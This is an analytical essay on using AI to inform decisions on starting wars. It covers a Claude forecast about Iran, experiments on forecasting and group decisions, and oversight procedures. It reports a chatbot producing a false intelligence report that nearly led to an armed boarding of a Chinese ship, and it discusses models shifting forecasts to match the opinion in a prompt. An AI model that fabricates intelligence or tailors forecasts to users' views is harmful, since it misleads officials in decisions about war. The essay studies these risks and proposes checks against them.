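Alex de Waal, who studies famine and conflict at Tufts University, tried to find out what an AI adviser would have told President Trump. In the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?*, he describes asking Claude for a 2,000-word memo from the national security adviser on the possible outcomes of joining an Israeli attack that began by killing Iran's supreme leader. He told Claude to use only material public by 26 February 2026, and it produced the memo in about four minutes.

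| Scenario in the memo | Probability | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid political collapse | 10–15% | Senior clerics chose Khamenei's son to succeed him |
| Prolonged regional war | 40–50% | The war lasted more than a month and spread to the Gulf states |
| Stalemate, with hardliners in firmer control | 35–45% | The new leader reportedly held even harder views than his father |
| Deal with factions of the Revolutionary Guards | Speculative | The two governments later reached a memorandum of understanding |

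The memo also predicted that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz without waiting for the military situation to become clear. It warned that the United States and Israel would have different goals in the war, and it advised the president to decide before the operation began whose target list would take priority. It ended by telling the administration to weigh the attack against alternatives such as sanctions and covert sabotage.

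This was good advice, and it looks better than Netanyahu's presentation, but it is a weak test of forecasting. The second and third scenarios overlap, since a long regional war can also leave hardliners in control, so it is hard to know which probability to score. Only the low probability of rapid collapse can be clearly scored as a success. Using 12.5%, the middle of the range, gives an excellent Brier score of about 0.016. But this is a single case, and governments rarely collapse quickly under bombing, so a low probability would usually score well.

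The wording of the request matters more, because De Waal asked for risks, and specifically for how Iran would retaliate, which built the expectation of retaliation into the question. A president who asked how to bring down the Iranian government in a month might have received a very different memo. De Waal also ran the test after the war had begun. He checked that all the sources Claude cited dated from 26 February or earlier, which was sensible but not sufficient, because if Claude had learned about the war in training or found later news while searching, it could have chosen the early sources that turned out to be right.

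A fair test would use a version of Claude from before the war, with no access to later news. Researchers would have to ask it many times, about opportunities as well as risks, and see how much its probabilities changed. If its estimate for rapid collapse stayed near 10% however they framed the question, that would be evidence that Claude could have corrected Netanyahu's forecast.

De Waal's single memo is slight evidence against the idea that Claude was bound to predict a quick victory. It can't show what Central Command's analysts received, because they had classified data and asked their own questions. The memo probably wouldn't have changed Trump's mind either, because a 10% to 15% chance of rapid collapse is roughly what Ratcliffe conveyed when he said that regime change could happen but was not an achievable objective.

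### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, a false intelligence report produced using AI circulated in the US military. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. It is the best-documented case of AI misleading American officials during the war, but it had nothing to do with the decision to attack Iran.

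According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the false report began when an analyst in a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other transmissions) and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. By the time officials discovered the mistake, armed personnel were getting ready to board and military aircraft were in the air. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

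Officials called off the operation after they looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report. They found that AI had produced the contents and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. The reason they looked again is not public. It could have been a routine check before any boarding, which would probably catch the next error too, or one officer's suspicion. CNN's sources also said that comparable errors had happened before and that the military had no common standard for catching them.

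Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. It fits the description of an error of commission, because the analyst had access to the underlying intelligence but passed on the chatbot's conclusion. It is less clear that the officers who received the report deferred to a machine, because they may not have known that one was involved. They trusted what looked like a colleague's work in a familiar format. Keating recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a computer's warning of American missiles was false, but Petrov knew that the warning came from a computer.

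Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs crisis simulations at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always failed to ask where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the sources. An episode from 1993, which involved no chatbot and did not lead to war, supports her first point. American officials insisted that a Chinese freighter, the Yinhe, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed it for weeks, and when inspectors finally searched it in Saudi Arabia, they found none.

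That history is also a reason to be cautious about the remark by one of CNN's sources that the false report "almost started a war". A boarding in 2026 would have been more dangerous than the inspection of the Yinhe, which China had agreed to. Armed Americans would have been seizing a Chinese ship during another war, and a sailor might have resisted. But China would still have had to decide to fight over it, and both governments had strong reasons not to.

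The incident most resembles the KGB's search for signs of an American attack, where the danger was being too sure of a threat. It doesn't involve overestimating military strength, and it doesn't support the claim about sycophancy, because nobody has reported what the analyst expected to find or how they worded the question. Such cargoes are rare, so even if a chatbot were right about 99% of ships, most of its alarms could be false, as in the earlier example of forecasting war. An officer who knew only the 99% figure could easily treat an alarm as near proof.

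The analyst's mistake was also easier to catch than a bad forecast of war. With aircraft already on their way, somebody went back to the manifest and the intercepts and saw that they did not support the conclusion. Nobody could have checked in February whether Iran's government would collapse.

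## Using AI to correct biased judgement

Officials can check the reasoning behind a forecast about a war before they know whether the forecast is right. If someone predicts that bombing will bring down a government, they can ask how often similar governments have fallen under bombing, whether the evidence would look any different if this government were going to survive, and how accurate the forecaster's earlier predictions were. Intelligence agencies tried to make such checks routine long before language models existed, but only some of their methods worked. The best argument for using AI to correct biased judgement is that it could apply the methods that worked every time, with little effort.

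### What structured analysis achieved

Structured analytic techniques are step-by-step procedures meant to stop analysts from jumping to conclusions. A 2004 American law required intelligence agencies to use them, after the failures that preceded the September 11 attacks and the invasion of Iraq. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. It is supposed to counter confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that supports what one already believes.

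An analyst using Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) draws a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst rates how consistent each item is with each hypothesis and removes items that fit them all equally well. The analyst then adds up only the inconsistencies for each hypothesis and favours the one with the lowest total.

This rule can favour a hypothesis that no report supports. Suppose four reports are strong evidence that an enemy will fight and one is strong evidence that it won't. The hypothesis that it will fight gets an inconsistency score of 2. One of the same five reports mildly contradicts the rival hypothesis that the enemy is bluffing, and the other four are neutral, so that hypothesis scores 1. ACH then favours the bluff because its score is lower. The procedure also has no step for considering how common each outcome is to begin with.

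Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested this technique (ACH) on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. Half of them, chosen at random, took a half-day course in ACH and then used it. The others worked however they liked. Each analyst had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 facts about him, such as the languages he spoke. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population and how common each trait was in it. From these figures, the researchers calculated a 46% chance that the man was a Conda and a 31% chance for the next most likely tribe.

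| What analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered how well each fact separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked whether the conclusion depended on their assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |

ACH encouraged two good habits but seems to have discouraged analysts from using base rates, meaning how likely each possibility is before anyone looks at the evidence. The published probabilities imply that the 12 facts fitted the Conda and Acanda tribes about equally well. The Conda were the better answer because there were six times as many of them.

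An experiment of this size could have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. Many analysts also failed to follow the technique they had just learned. Only 5 of the 25 relied solely on inconsistent evidence, and only one applied the rating scale consistently. Still, the results do little to justify agencies' faith in ACH.

Simple arithmetic helped much more. The analysts also gave a probability for each of the four tribes. These should have added up to 100%, but on average they came to 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other. Adjusting each analyst's figures to total 100% cut the average error by 35%, and averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 analysts cut it by 61%. Neither step needs AI, and any agency could have adopted both decades ago.

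### What forecasting tournaments achieved

In 2011 the American intelligence community's research agency began a tournament to find better ways of forecasting world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments that the winning team, which included the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran during the first two years. The team's volunteers forecast 199 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012.

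The researchers gave some randomly chosen volunteers about 45 minutes of training in probability, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence. They also put some volunteers into online teams whose members shared information and criticised one another's reasoning. In the second year, they named the 60 best performers from the first year superforecasters and placed them in elite teams.

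The table gives Brier scores for the second year, on questions that stayed open for at least a month. The researchers used the original version of the score, which runs from 0 to 2. On this scale, someone who always answers 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals without training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Individuals with training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
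| Teams without training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Teams with training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Teamwork helped more than training, and training added little for people already in teams. The superforecasters' large lead reflects talent as well as teamwork, because the researchers had picked them for their earlier scores. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6% to 11% over four years of tournaments, a modest gain, but very few remedies for overconfidence take so little time.

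Regular scoring may also have helped, but the experiments can't show how much, because every volunteer received scores. Unlike an air force estimating what bombing will achieve, the volunteers had no stake in which answer proved right. They earned a fixed payment for taking part, and public rankings rewarded accuracy.

### AI assistants for human forecasters

A language model can coach a forecaster on every question, which no training course can do. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of this idea, run in November 2023. The researchers asked 991 people six questions about the end of that year, including how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in December and what the rouble would be worth. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Another had the same model with instructions to be overconfident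 and neglect base rates. The control group had a weaker model that would not make forecasts.

Average errors were 24% smaller with the good assistant than in the control group, and 28% smaller with the bad one. This is odd because, when the researchers asked the assistants directly, the bad one overestimated the number of migrants by 471%, while the good one was off by 20%. One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, strongly affected the comparison. Without it, errors were 41% smaller with the good assistant and 29% smaller with the bad one, although the researchers did this analysis only after seeing the results.

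One possible explanation is that most participants had no idea how many commercial flights operate in a day, so even a poor estimate kept them from guessing wildly. If so, AI would help much less when people already have a firm view of the question. The experiment measured the size of people's errors but not how sure they were, so it doesn't show that the assistants reduced overprecision. AI forecasts have improved a great deal since 2023 and now match those of very skilled people, but the experiment doesn't show what happens when such a forecast contradicts a user's firm belief.

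### Making the evidence do some work

An AI system could put the base rate at the top of every assessment and then estimate how much each piece of evidence should change it. Suppose that 5% of governments in a similar position have fallen within three months of an enemy starting to bomb them. An analyst has a report of street protests, which occurred in 80% of the cases where the government fell but also in 60% of those where it survived. By Bayes' rule, the report should raise the estimated chance of collapse from 5% to only about 7%.

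Now suppose the report says senior officers are refusing orders, which happened in 40% of the cases of collapse and 5% of the others. This should raise the chance of collapse from 5% to about 30%. Both reports are consistent with collapse, and an excited minister might cite either, but only the second should raise the estimate much.

These percentages are invented, and a real system would have to estimate them from a few imperfectly comparable cases. Writing them down would still be useful, because an official who thinks the protests are more significant would have to say which percentage is wrong. His colleagues could dispute that more easily than his feeling that the protests are a good sign.

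Language models can also list possibilities that nobody has raised. A cabinet debating whether the enemy's government will surrender or collapse may forget that hardliners could take it over. *Before the Action* (2026) tests this ability by having 15 models propose hypotheses for 988 cases, either directly or using 12 structured techniques, including analysis of competing hypotheses. The test evaluates only the models' hypotheses, so it can't show whether analysts who read them would reason better.

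A longer list of hypotheses could make judgement worse. In the tribes experiment, people gave four separate possibilities probabilities that added up to far more than 100%. Similarly, a model that describes ten vivid ways for an enemy to collapse might make collapse seem more likely than it is. The software should therefore make users divide 100% among all the hypotheses, including the less vivid one that the enemy will hold out.

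### Learning from past judgements

Few agencies score their old forecasts systematically, partly because someone has to read thousands of documents, decide what phrases like "a serious possibility" meant, and find out what happened. A language model could do much of this work. Wars are too rare for forecasts of war alone to give a useful score, but assessments written before a war contain many smaller predictions, such as whether an ally will allow the use of its airfields or whether a rival will mobilise its reserves. An agency could score hundreds of these each year.

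Friedman's survey suggests how much correction could help. On the simpler Brier scale, which runs from 0 to 1, the officials' 90% judgements, which were right 57% of the time, score about 0.35. That is worse than answering 50% every time. If software had replaced each 90% with 57%, the score would have improved to about 0.25, even though the officials had learned nothing new.

Such a correction has to be based on past judgements of the same kind as those it is meant to correct. The Canadian intelligence forecasts that Friedman cites were too cautious, so the correction that suits the officials he studied would have made them worse. An agency that scored only its routine forecasts might likewise derive the wrong correction for its judgements about a war.

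AI might also teach people to be less sure of themselves. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged the probability that pictures of white blood cells showed signs of cancer. They practised with an AI system that was right 94% of the time, then took a test without it. During practice, some saw the system's original probabilities, which were more cautious than its accuracy justified. Others saw either well-calibrated probabilities, most close to 0% or 100%, or only the system's yes-or-no answers.

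Only the people who had seen the cautious version became better calibrated, and their calibration error fell by about a third. Their accuracy rose slightly, but so did everyone else's. They seem mainly to have learned to give less extreme answers, which would have helped 96% of Friedman's officials.

The well-calibrated version's failure suggests that officials who see an AI system give rightly confident answers to hundreds of easy questions may come to sound just as sure about hard ones. The paper cites a 2025 experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence moved towards the AI's. Most participants were overconfident from the start and became worse calibrated. A ministry could use deliberately cautious forecasts in training, but using them for real decisions would be a bad idea because leaders need the most accurate probability available.

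### AI as devil's advocate

A devil's advocate argues against the option a group prefers, whatever their own view. People often do this badly. Colleagues know the advocate is playing a part, and the advocate may go easy on a powerful superior. A language model has no career to protect and can generate objections at every meeting.

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three people to choose the best of three job candidates in an online chat. Each member had some facts that everybody knew and some that nobody else knew. Each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so the group had to pool them to find the best one. In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the conversation and summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members, or argued for another candidate when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. It was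 not told which candidate was best.

With the AI's help, 56.5% of groups chose the best candidate, compared with 32.6% without it. It made no difference whether the AI wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. This is some of the best evidence that AI can improve a collective decision. The task resembles a real problem in government, where the defence ministry may know how many missiles remain and the foreign ministry may know why the enemy won't give in.

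However, the design doesn't separate the effect of the devil's advocate from that of the summaries and prompts. A group also counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with AI were much more likely to be unanimous. Some of the gain may therefore reflect more agreement, which a cabinet doesn't always need, instead of better reasoning. Even when the AI wrote to everyone, groups mentioned on average only 2.3 of the six privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without AI. Participants also had good reason to share what they knew, because they would earn a bonus only if the whole group chose correctly, whereas rival agencies often have reasons to withhold information.

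Rank makes dissent harder. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) formed 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", and told the seniors that they would decide whether the junior got a bonus. The researchers gave the juniors reasons to prefer a different option from the seniors. In one version, an AI system regularly questioned the group's view. In another, the junior could also privately send the AI objections, which it reworded and posted as its own.

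Juniors liked the version that only questioned the group. On a seven-point scale, they rated their overall experience of the discussion at 4.92, compared with 3.79 without AI. When the AI passed on their objections, the rating was only 2.92, and they felt less safe speaking up, although the researchers had designed this version to protect them. Several said the group had ignored their points, and one senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

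In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), groups chose what their senior members wanted about 80% of the time. The tasks had no correct answer, so this doesn't prove that the seniors were wrong, but it shows that a pleasant discussion may have little effect on the result. An AI devil's advocate made one junior member feel less isolated, but its effect on decisions was subtle. Another junior thought that if the outcome was going to be the same anyway, it was better to save the effort.

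Officials who pass on an unwelcome view through a machine may make it easier to dismiss. When Cyrus Vance opposed the 1980 mission to rescue the American hostages in Iran, his objection carried the authority of a secretary of state who could resign, and he did. Carter went ahead anyway, but he would have found it even easier to dismiss the same words from a chatbot.

Asking people a question may correct their bias better than giving them a counterargument. Dhami and colleagues point to older experiments in which people were less likely to dismiss unwelcome evidence after imagining how they would have judged it if it had pointed the other way. An AI system could ask a minister to do the same each time he rejected a report. He would have to find the flaw in his reasoning himself, and might take it more seriously than one a machine had pointed out.

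### Whether AI would strengthen or weaken judgement

The philosopher Karina Vold argues that AI could strengthen the reasoning of senior commanders, who advise leaders on what force can achieve. Commanders rely heavily on intuition, and Vold wants AI to sharpen that intuition rather than replace it. A system could compare many possible plans and rank the best ones. It could draw diagrams and run alternative simulations that challenge a commander's understanding of the situation. It could also warn commanders, through a device such as a smartwatch, when they are too tired to think clearly. Vold lists these as possible benefits to weigh against serious risks and does not recommend adopting the systems.

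The warning about fatigue is the most modest of these proposals and perhaps the easiest to defend. Exhausted people made decisions in the White House in the days after September 11, and the case for sleep doesn't depend on a theory of war. The ranking of plans is more doubtful. Vold suggests training such systems on military manuals and past battles, so they might well repeat existing doctrine. A list of the best ways to attack also leaves out the option of not attacking. And few commanders get enough practice and feedback on starting wars to develop good intuition about it.

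Neil Renic, who studies the ethics of war, fears that reliance on AI would weaken moral and political judgement. He thinks good judgement about war includes a sense of tragedy, an awareness that leaders cannot fully control the effects of force and may do wrong even for good reasons. Software that presents war as a problem with a best solution could dull that awareness. Erskine and Miller worry that language models imitate reflection so well that leaders will mistake their output for considered judgement and hand over responsibility. They add that such models only produce probable text and do not seek the truth. That is a good reason not to treat a model as a moral adviser, but a weaker reason to ignore its forecasts, because anyone can check a forecast against events, whatever produced it.

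Renic's concern is hard to test because there is no measure of moral judgement like the Brier score. The experiment with blood cells shows that practice with AI can improve a skill that people then use without it, but judging probabilities is a much narrower skill than deciding whether a war is justified. Renic also gives earlier leaders a lot of credit for their sense of tragedy, but the presidents who escalated the war in Vietnam and invaded Iraq did so without chatbots. The risk seems greatest if discussing a forecast takes up time that a cabinet would otherwise have spent on what the war is for and who would die in it, since a probability of victory covers neither.

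### Why better analysis may not change the decision

AI can correct a leader's error only if its estimate is better than the leader's on the question at hand and stays the same when the leader dislikes it. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) calls the ability to reach a correct conclusion intelligence and the ability to keep to it under pressure integrity, and warns that choosing models by their scores on ordinary benchmarks may favour intelligence over integrity. A ministry could test for both by giving a model data with a known answer and then pressing it for a different one.

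The leader must then move towards the estimate, and much of the correction can be lost before it changes his view. In the example of states A and B, the leaders' errors were 15 and 10 points, and they could settle only if those errors totalled no more than 20. Suppose A's analysts share their president's belief in a 65% chance of victory, and an accurate system estimates 50%. The analysts average the two figures and report 57.5%. The president moves 30% of the way from his own figure to theirs, which leaves him at 62.75%. The system has halved the analysts' error but removed only 15% of the president's.

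If B's government did the same, the two leaders' errors would still total 21.25 points, and no settlement would satisfy both. If each leader instead saw the system's own figure and gave it the same 30% weight, the errors would total 17.5 points, and the leaders could settle. In either case, the system would look very successful in an experiment on analysts alone.

Finally, correcting a leader's estimate of his chance of victory matters only if his decision depends on it. A leader who would attack at any chance above 40% will attack whether he believes the chance is 65% or 50%. For the same reason, better forecasts would probably not have changed Lyndon Johnson's decision to bomb North Vietnam or Donald Trump's to attack Iran.

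A leader may also use better analysis only to improve his war plan. If a system predicts that the army will run out of interceptors in three weeks, he can call off the war or buy more interceptors. Buying more may be sensible, but the system has then made him more confident about fighting.

AI is most likely to change a decision when a leader is undecided, believes that the odds matter, and hasn't yet told the public what he will do. A ministry that wants its forecast to have influence should therefore produce it while the leader is still deciding whether to threaten war. Rovner's work suggests that after a public threat, he may want intelligence mainly to support the threat.

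## Rules and procedures for AI advice on the use of force

Governments have written many rules for AI in weapons but very few for AI that advises leaders on whether to start a war. The European Union's AI Act, one of the broadest laws on the technology, exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The American and international AI rules that apply to armed forces mostly concern how they fight.

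### What the existing rules cover

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets a person has selected.

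Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, note that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They want the Pentagon to extend it to such software and to require a named person accountable for each engagement and human review of every target the AI suggests. These two requirements would not cover a forecast that an enemy government will collapse, because it is neither an engagement nor a target. Their proposals for logs and training would apply more easily to decisions on war.

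In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September. His memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026), calls for AI that respects the chain of command, but it doesn't mention decisions to start a war or call for the directive to cover advice. The public argument over the update was also about weapons. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discussed disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon, and Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed revision could shorten testing or limit commanders' judgement.

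The memorandum also cancelled President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, whose accompanying framework prohibited certain uses of AI, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The framework barred agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output unless they clearly warned readers. That rule was apparently still in force in spring 2026, when it failed to stop the false report about the Chinese ship from circulating.

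EPIC, a privacy group, sees the new memorandum as removing safeguards, while Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees signs of a more cautious approach. Both have a point, because Trump told agencies to adopt AI faster but also ordered standard methods for testing it and a curriculum on its capabilities and limitations. How much the testing and curriculum help will depend on whether agencies comply. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog, in which officials said that Pentagon AI projects did not always closely follow the department's own guidelines.

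By November 2023, 51 countries had signed the Political Declaration on military AI. Under the declaration, which isn't legally binding, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and guard against automation bias. Erskine and Miller read the declaration as being about weapons and the law on how armies fight, but the training clause is worded more broadly. A defence ministry could reasonably apply it to analysts who forecast wars, though a president seems less likely to take the training.

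The Blueprint for Action, which 61 states supported at a summit in Seoul in 2024, comes closer to addressing the decision to go to war. It lists miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks of military AI, and it refers to the United Nations Charter. But it is also non-binding and largely aspirational. Erskine and Miller offer several reasons why regulators have neglected AI advice on war: such advice seems harmless compared with a weapon, much of the software also has civilian uses, and governments discuss going to war in secret and don't want outsiders to limit their right to decide.

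Nuclear weapons are the exception. France, Britain and the United States promised in 2022 to maintain human control of nuclear decisions, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the same principle in November 2024. The American pledge to keep a human "in the loop" is the strongest because it covers actions critical to "informing" a president's decision as well as those critical to carrying it out. Even so, having an analyst read an AI's warning and pass it to the president would satisfy the pledge. None of these pledges applies to a conventional war, and the American ones all date from Biden's administration.

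### Why a human decision at the end is not enough

A president who must approve every attack can reject a bad recommendation, but he can't choose an option that nobody shows him. Suppose his staff asks a decision-support system to rank twelve ways of dealing with a rival's missile programme, four of which involve no fighting. The system ranks them by how many missiles each would eliminate within a month. The four peaceful options would eliminate none that quickly, so they rank last, and the briefing includes only the top three options, all of them bombing plans. The president picks the most limited one and believes he has been cautious.

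Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe this as a system that structures "the decision space before the human enters it." The harm in the example came from an ordinary choice of what to measure, and it could happen without anyone deferring to the machine's first recommendation.

A leader's approval does not guard against optimism in a model's advice if he is just as optimistic, or if the way he worded the question made the advice optimistic.

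In Erskine's collection of policy briefs, the sociologist Jenny Davis argues that the people in the loop should be senior experts on the subject, such as intelligence specialists, rather than mainly technicians. That should help if the experts are involved before anyone has settled the question and the list of options. An expert on the enemy's politics who sees only the final three bombing plans is, much like the president, left to judge options that have already been narrowed down.

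International law already governs the decision to use force, however a government reaches it. Ashley Deeks, a law professor writing in the same collection, thinks a state that wrongly uses force because of an AI error would probably break the law unless its mistake was honest and objectively reasonable. This gives governments some reason to test their systems and keep records. But the law she discusses concerns whether a state was entitled to use force, so a state does not breach the UN Charter merely by being too optimistic about winning.

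### Procedures for making and using a forecast

Officials could write down their own estimates before they see the model's. This is meant to reduce automation bias, and it also shows when officials agree only because they adopted the model's estimate. Suppose three advisers privately put the chance of victory at 75%, 70% and 35%, the model's estimate is 65%, and all three then tell the president "about 65%." Without the earlier figures, the president would not know that one adviser had thought victory unlikely.

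Some experimental evidence supports this. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of making people think before they took an AI's advice on reducing the carbohydrates in a meal. One was to make them answer before seeing the advice. Taken together, the three methods reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with only showing people the advice and an explanation, but people disliked the methods that worked best. In the aircraft experiments, some participants switched to the AI's wrong answers even after answering first. An official who has announced a figure may also defend it out of pride, so the first estimates should be private.

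To reduce overprecision, each forecast could include a range, the number of past cases behind it, its main sources and a note of which parts AI wrote. American intelligence agencies already have a standard for describing uncertainty, in which "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%. In 2017, Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser tested how numerical probabilities affect national security professionals. When assessments gave probabilities as numbers, the professionals were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering more information. But when they estimated the probabilities themselves, using numbers increased their overconfidence. This suggests that leaders should receive numerical forecasts, and that the people who produce them need practice and feedback.

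Erskine also wants software to include warnings about its limits. A warning that never changes will probably have little effect. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of the drug-safety alerts on their computers. A warning such as "Based on four wars, none of them since 1991" would be harder to ignore than "AI can make mistakes", because it gives the reader a specific reason for doubt.

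To check for sycophancy, an analyst could run the earlier test with opposed prompts on the question at hand and show ministers both answers. If the model gives a 72% chance of victory when told that the general staff expects to win and 44% when told that it expects to lose, ministers know that an opinion in the prompt can move the forecast by 28 points. They shouldn't simply average the two answers, because there is no particular reason to think 58% is right. Nobody has shown that ministers decide better after seeing both figures.

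An agency could also fix the wording, the settings and the number of runs in advance, and then keep every result. This would make it harder for officials to run several assessments and pick the one they like. Medical researchers have a similar opportunity when they can choose which result to emphasise after a trial. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main measure of success beforehand. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the drop, but it is large enough to suggest that registration mattered. An official could still choose favourable settings before the first run, so a rival agency should see the settings too.

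Scoring forecasts afterwards targets both overestimation and overprecision. It can't correct the forecast for the present crisis, but it can show which analysts and models to trust next time. In Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting tournament run by the British government, 1,300 civil servants answered questions such as whether China would invade Taiwan. To score war assessments fairly, an agency would also have to include the smaller predictions made in crises where leaders decided not to go to war.

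### Dissent, training and oversight

Formal protection for dissent is meant to counter groupthink and the fear of giving a superior bad news. Since 1971 the US State Department has had a Dissent Channel, where diplomats can object to a policy and receive a reply, with protection from retaliation. Dissent can also favour war. In 2016, 51 diplomats used the channel to urge military strikes against the Syrian government, which President Barack Obama did not order.

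In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a sincere dissenter prompted more original thinking than someone assigned to play devil's advocate. This is a reason to protect real objectors even if an AI can generate objections. Dissenters would need access to the same model, data and settings as the officials they disagree with, and a written answer to their objections before the decision is made.

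In Erskine's collection, Yee-Kuang Heng, a political scientist at the University of Tokyo, proposes that governments teach analysts how AI systems fail, give an office the job of challenging assessments that use AI, and make such challenges routine before a crisis begins. Britain already has parts of this. After a British inquiry into the Iraq war criticised the case for invading, the Ministry of Defence published a handbook in 2018 on how to question a plan, and in 2022 it set up an Office of Net Assessment and Challenge.

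The evidence for training is mixed. West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, but this may have been because they were better at the task. People with a little knowledge of AI relied on it most, so training a few officials thoroughly may do more good than giving everyone a short course.

The record of official challengers is no better. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside experts, known as Team B, reassess Soviet strength. Most of its members already thought the agency too complacent, and the group overestimated the threat, predicting roughly twice as many Backfire bombers by 1984 as the Soviet Union turned out to have. A challenge office needs members who disagree with one another, and someone should score its forecasts. Allies can also question each other's assessments, but before the 2026 Iran war the most optimistic forecast came from an ally, Israel.

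Sienknecht proposes an oversight body to close the responsibility gap described earlier. It would sit within the military and have strong links to the political, legal and economic systems. Its members would include lawyers, ethicists, engineers, decision-makers, people from civil society, and the software's developers and installers. They would advise those deciding on the use of force.

The argument for an oversight body is theoretical, and no government has tested one for decisions on war. Its broad membership would bring in people who can question a forecast's assumptions. But developers would be judging their own products, and a body inside the military might come to share the military's hopes. A president whose war went badly could also use the body as a new source of political cover, by saying that it had approved the system. To limit that risk, the body could publish or archive its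 objections under its members' names. It would also have to examine how officials used the forecast, since they can put a loaded question to a technically sound model.

### Time, secrecy and leaders who avoid the rules

Most of these procedures are a small burden compared with a war, and several take only minutes, but a determined leader can easily avoid them.

| Procedure | Time needed in a crisis | How a leader could avoid it |
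|---|---|---|
| Recording officials' own estimates first | Minutes | Consult the model alone |
| Stating uncertainty and sources | Minutes, if the software fills in the form | Read only the headline figure |
| Opposed prompts | Minutes | Ask for one version only |
| Keeping every run | Almost none | Use a system with no log |
| Scoring forecasts later | None | Ignore the scores |
| Protecting dissent | Hours or days | Leave the dissenter out of the meeting |
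| Oversight body | Days, unless it has approved the system beforehand | Not consult it, or dismiss its members |

Osonde Osoba, a researcher on AI governance, uses a hypothetical case in Erskine's collection to warn that slow procedures could weaken deterrence, because an enemy might attack if it expects a long delay before any response. This objection is serious when leaders may have only minutes to respond, as Soviet planners feared in the 1980s, but much weaker when a government chooses to start a war. Before the 2026 Iran war, about two weeks passed between Netanyahu's presentation and Trump's final meeting, which was long enough for procedures that take minutes or days. A government could exempt responses to an attack already under way and still require the full procedure before starting a war.

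Secrecy is harder to deal with. An enemy who obtained a complete record of forecasts might learn that an attack was coming and which weaknesses worried the planners. Leaders therefore restrict such material to a few people, often the ones who already favour the plan. One compromise is to give a small permanent staff access to every forecast and let legislators inspect the record later. The staff could raise objections in time to affect the decision, but nobody outside would know if the leader overruled them.

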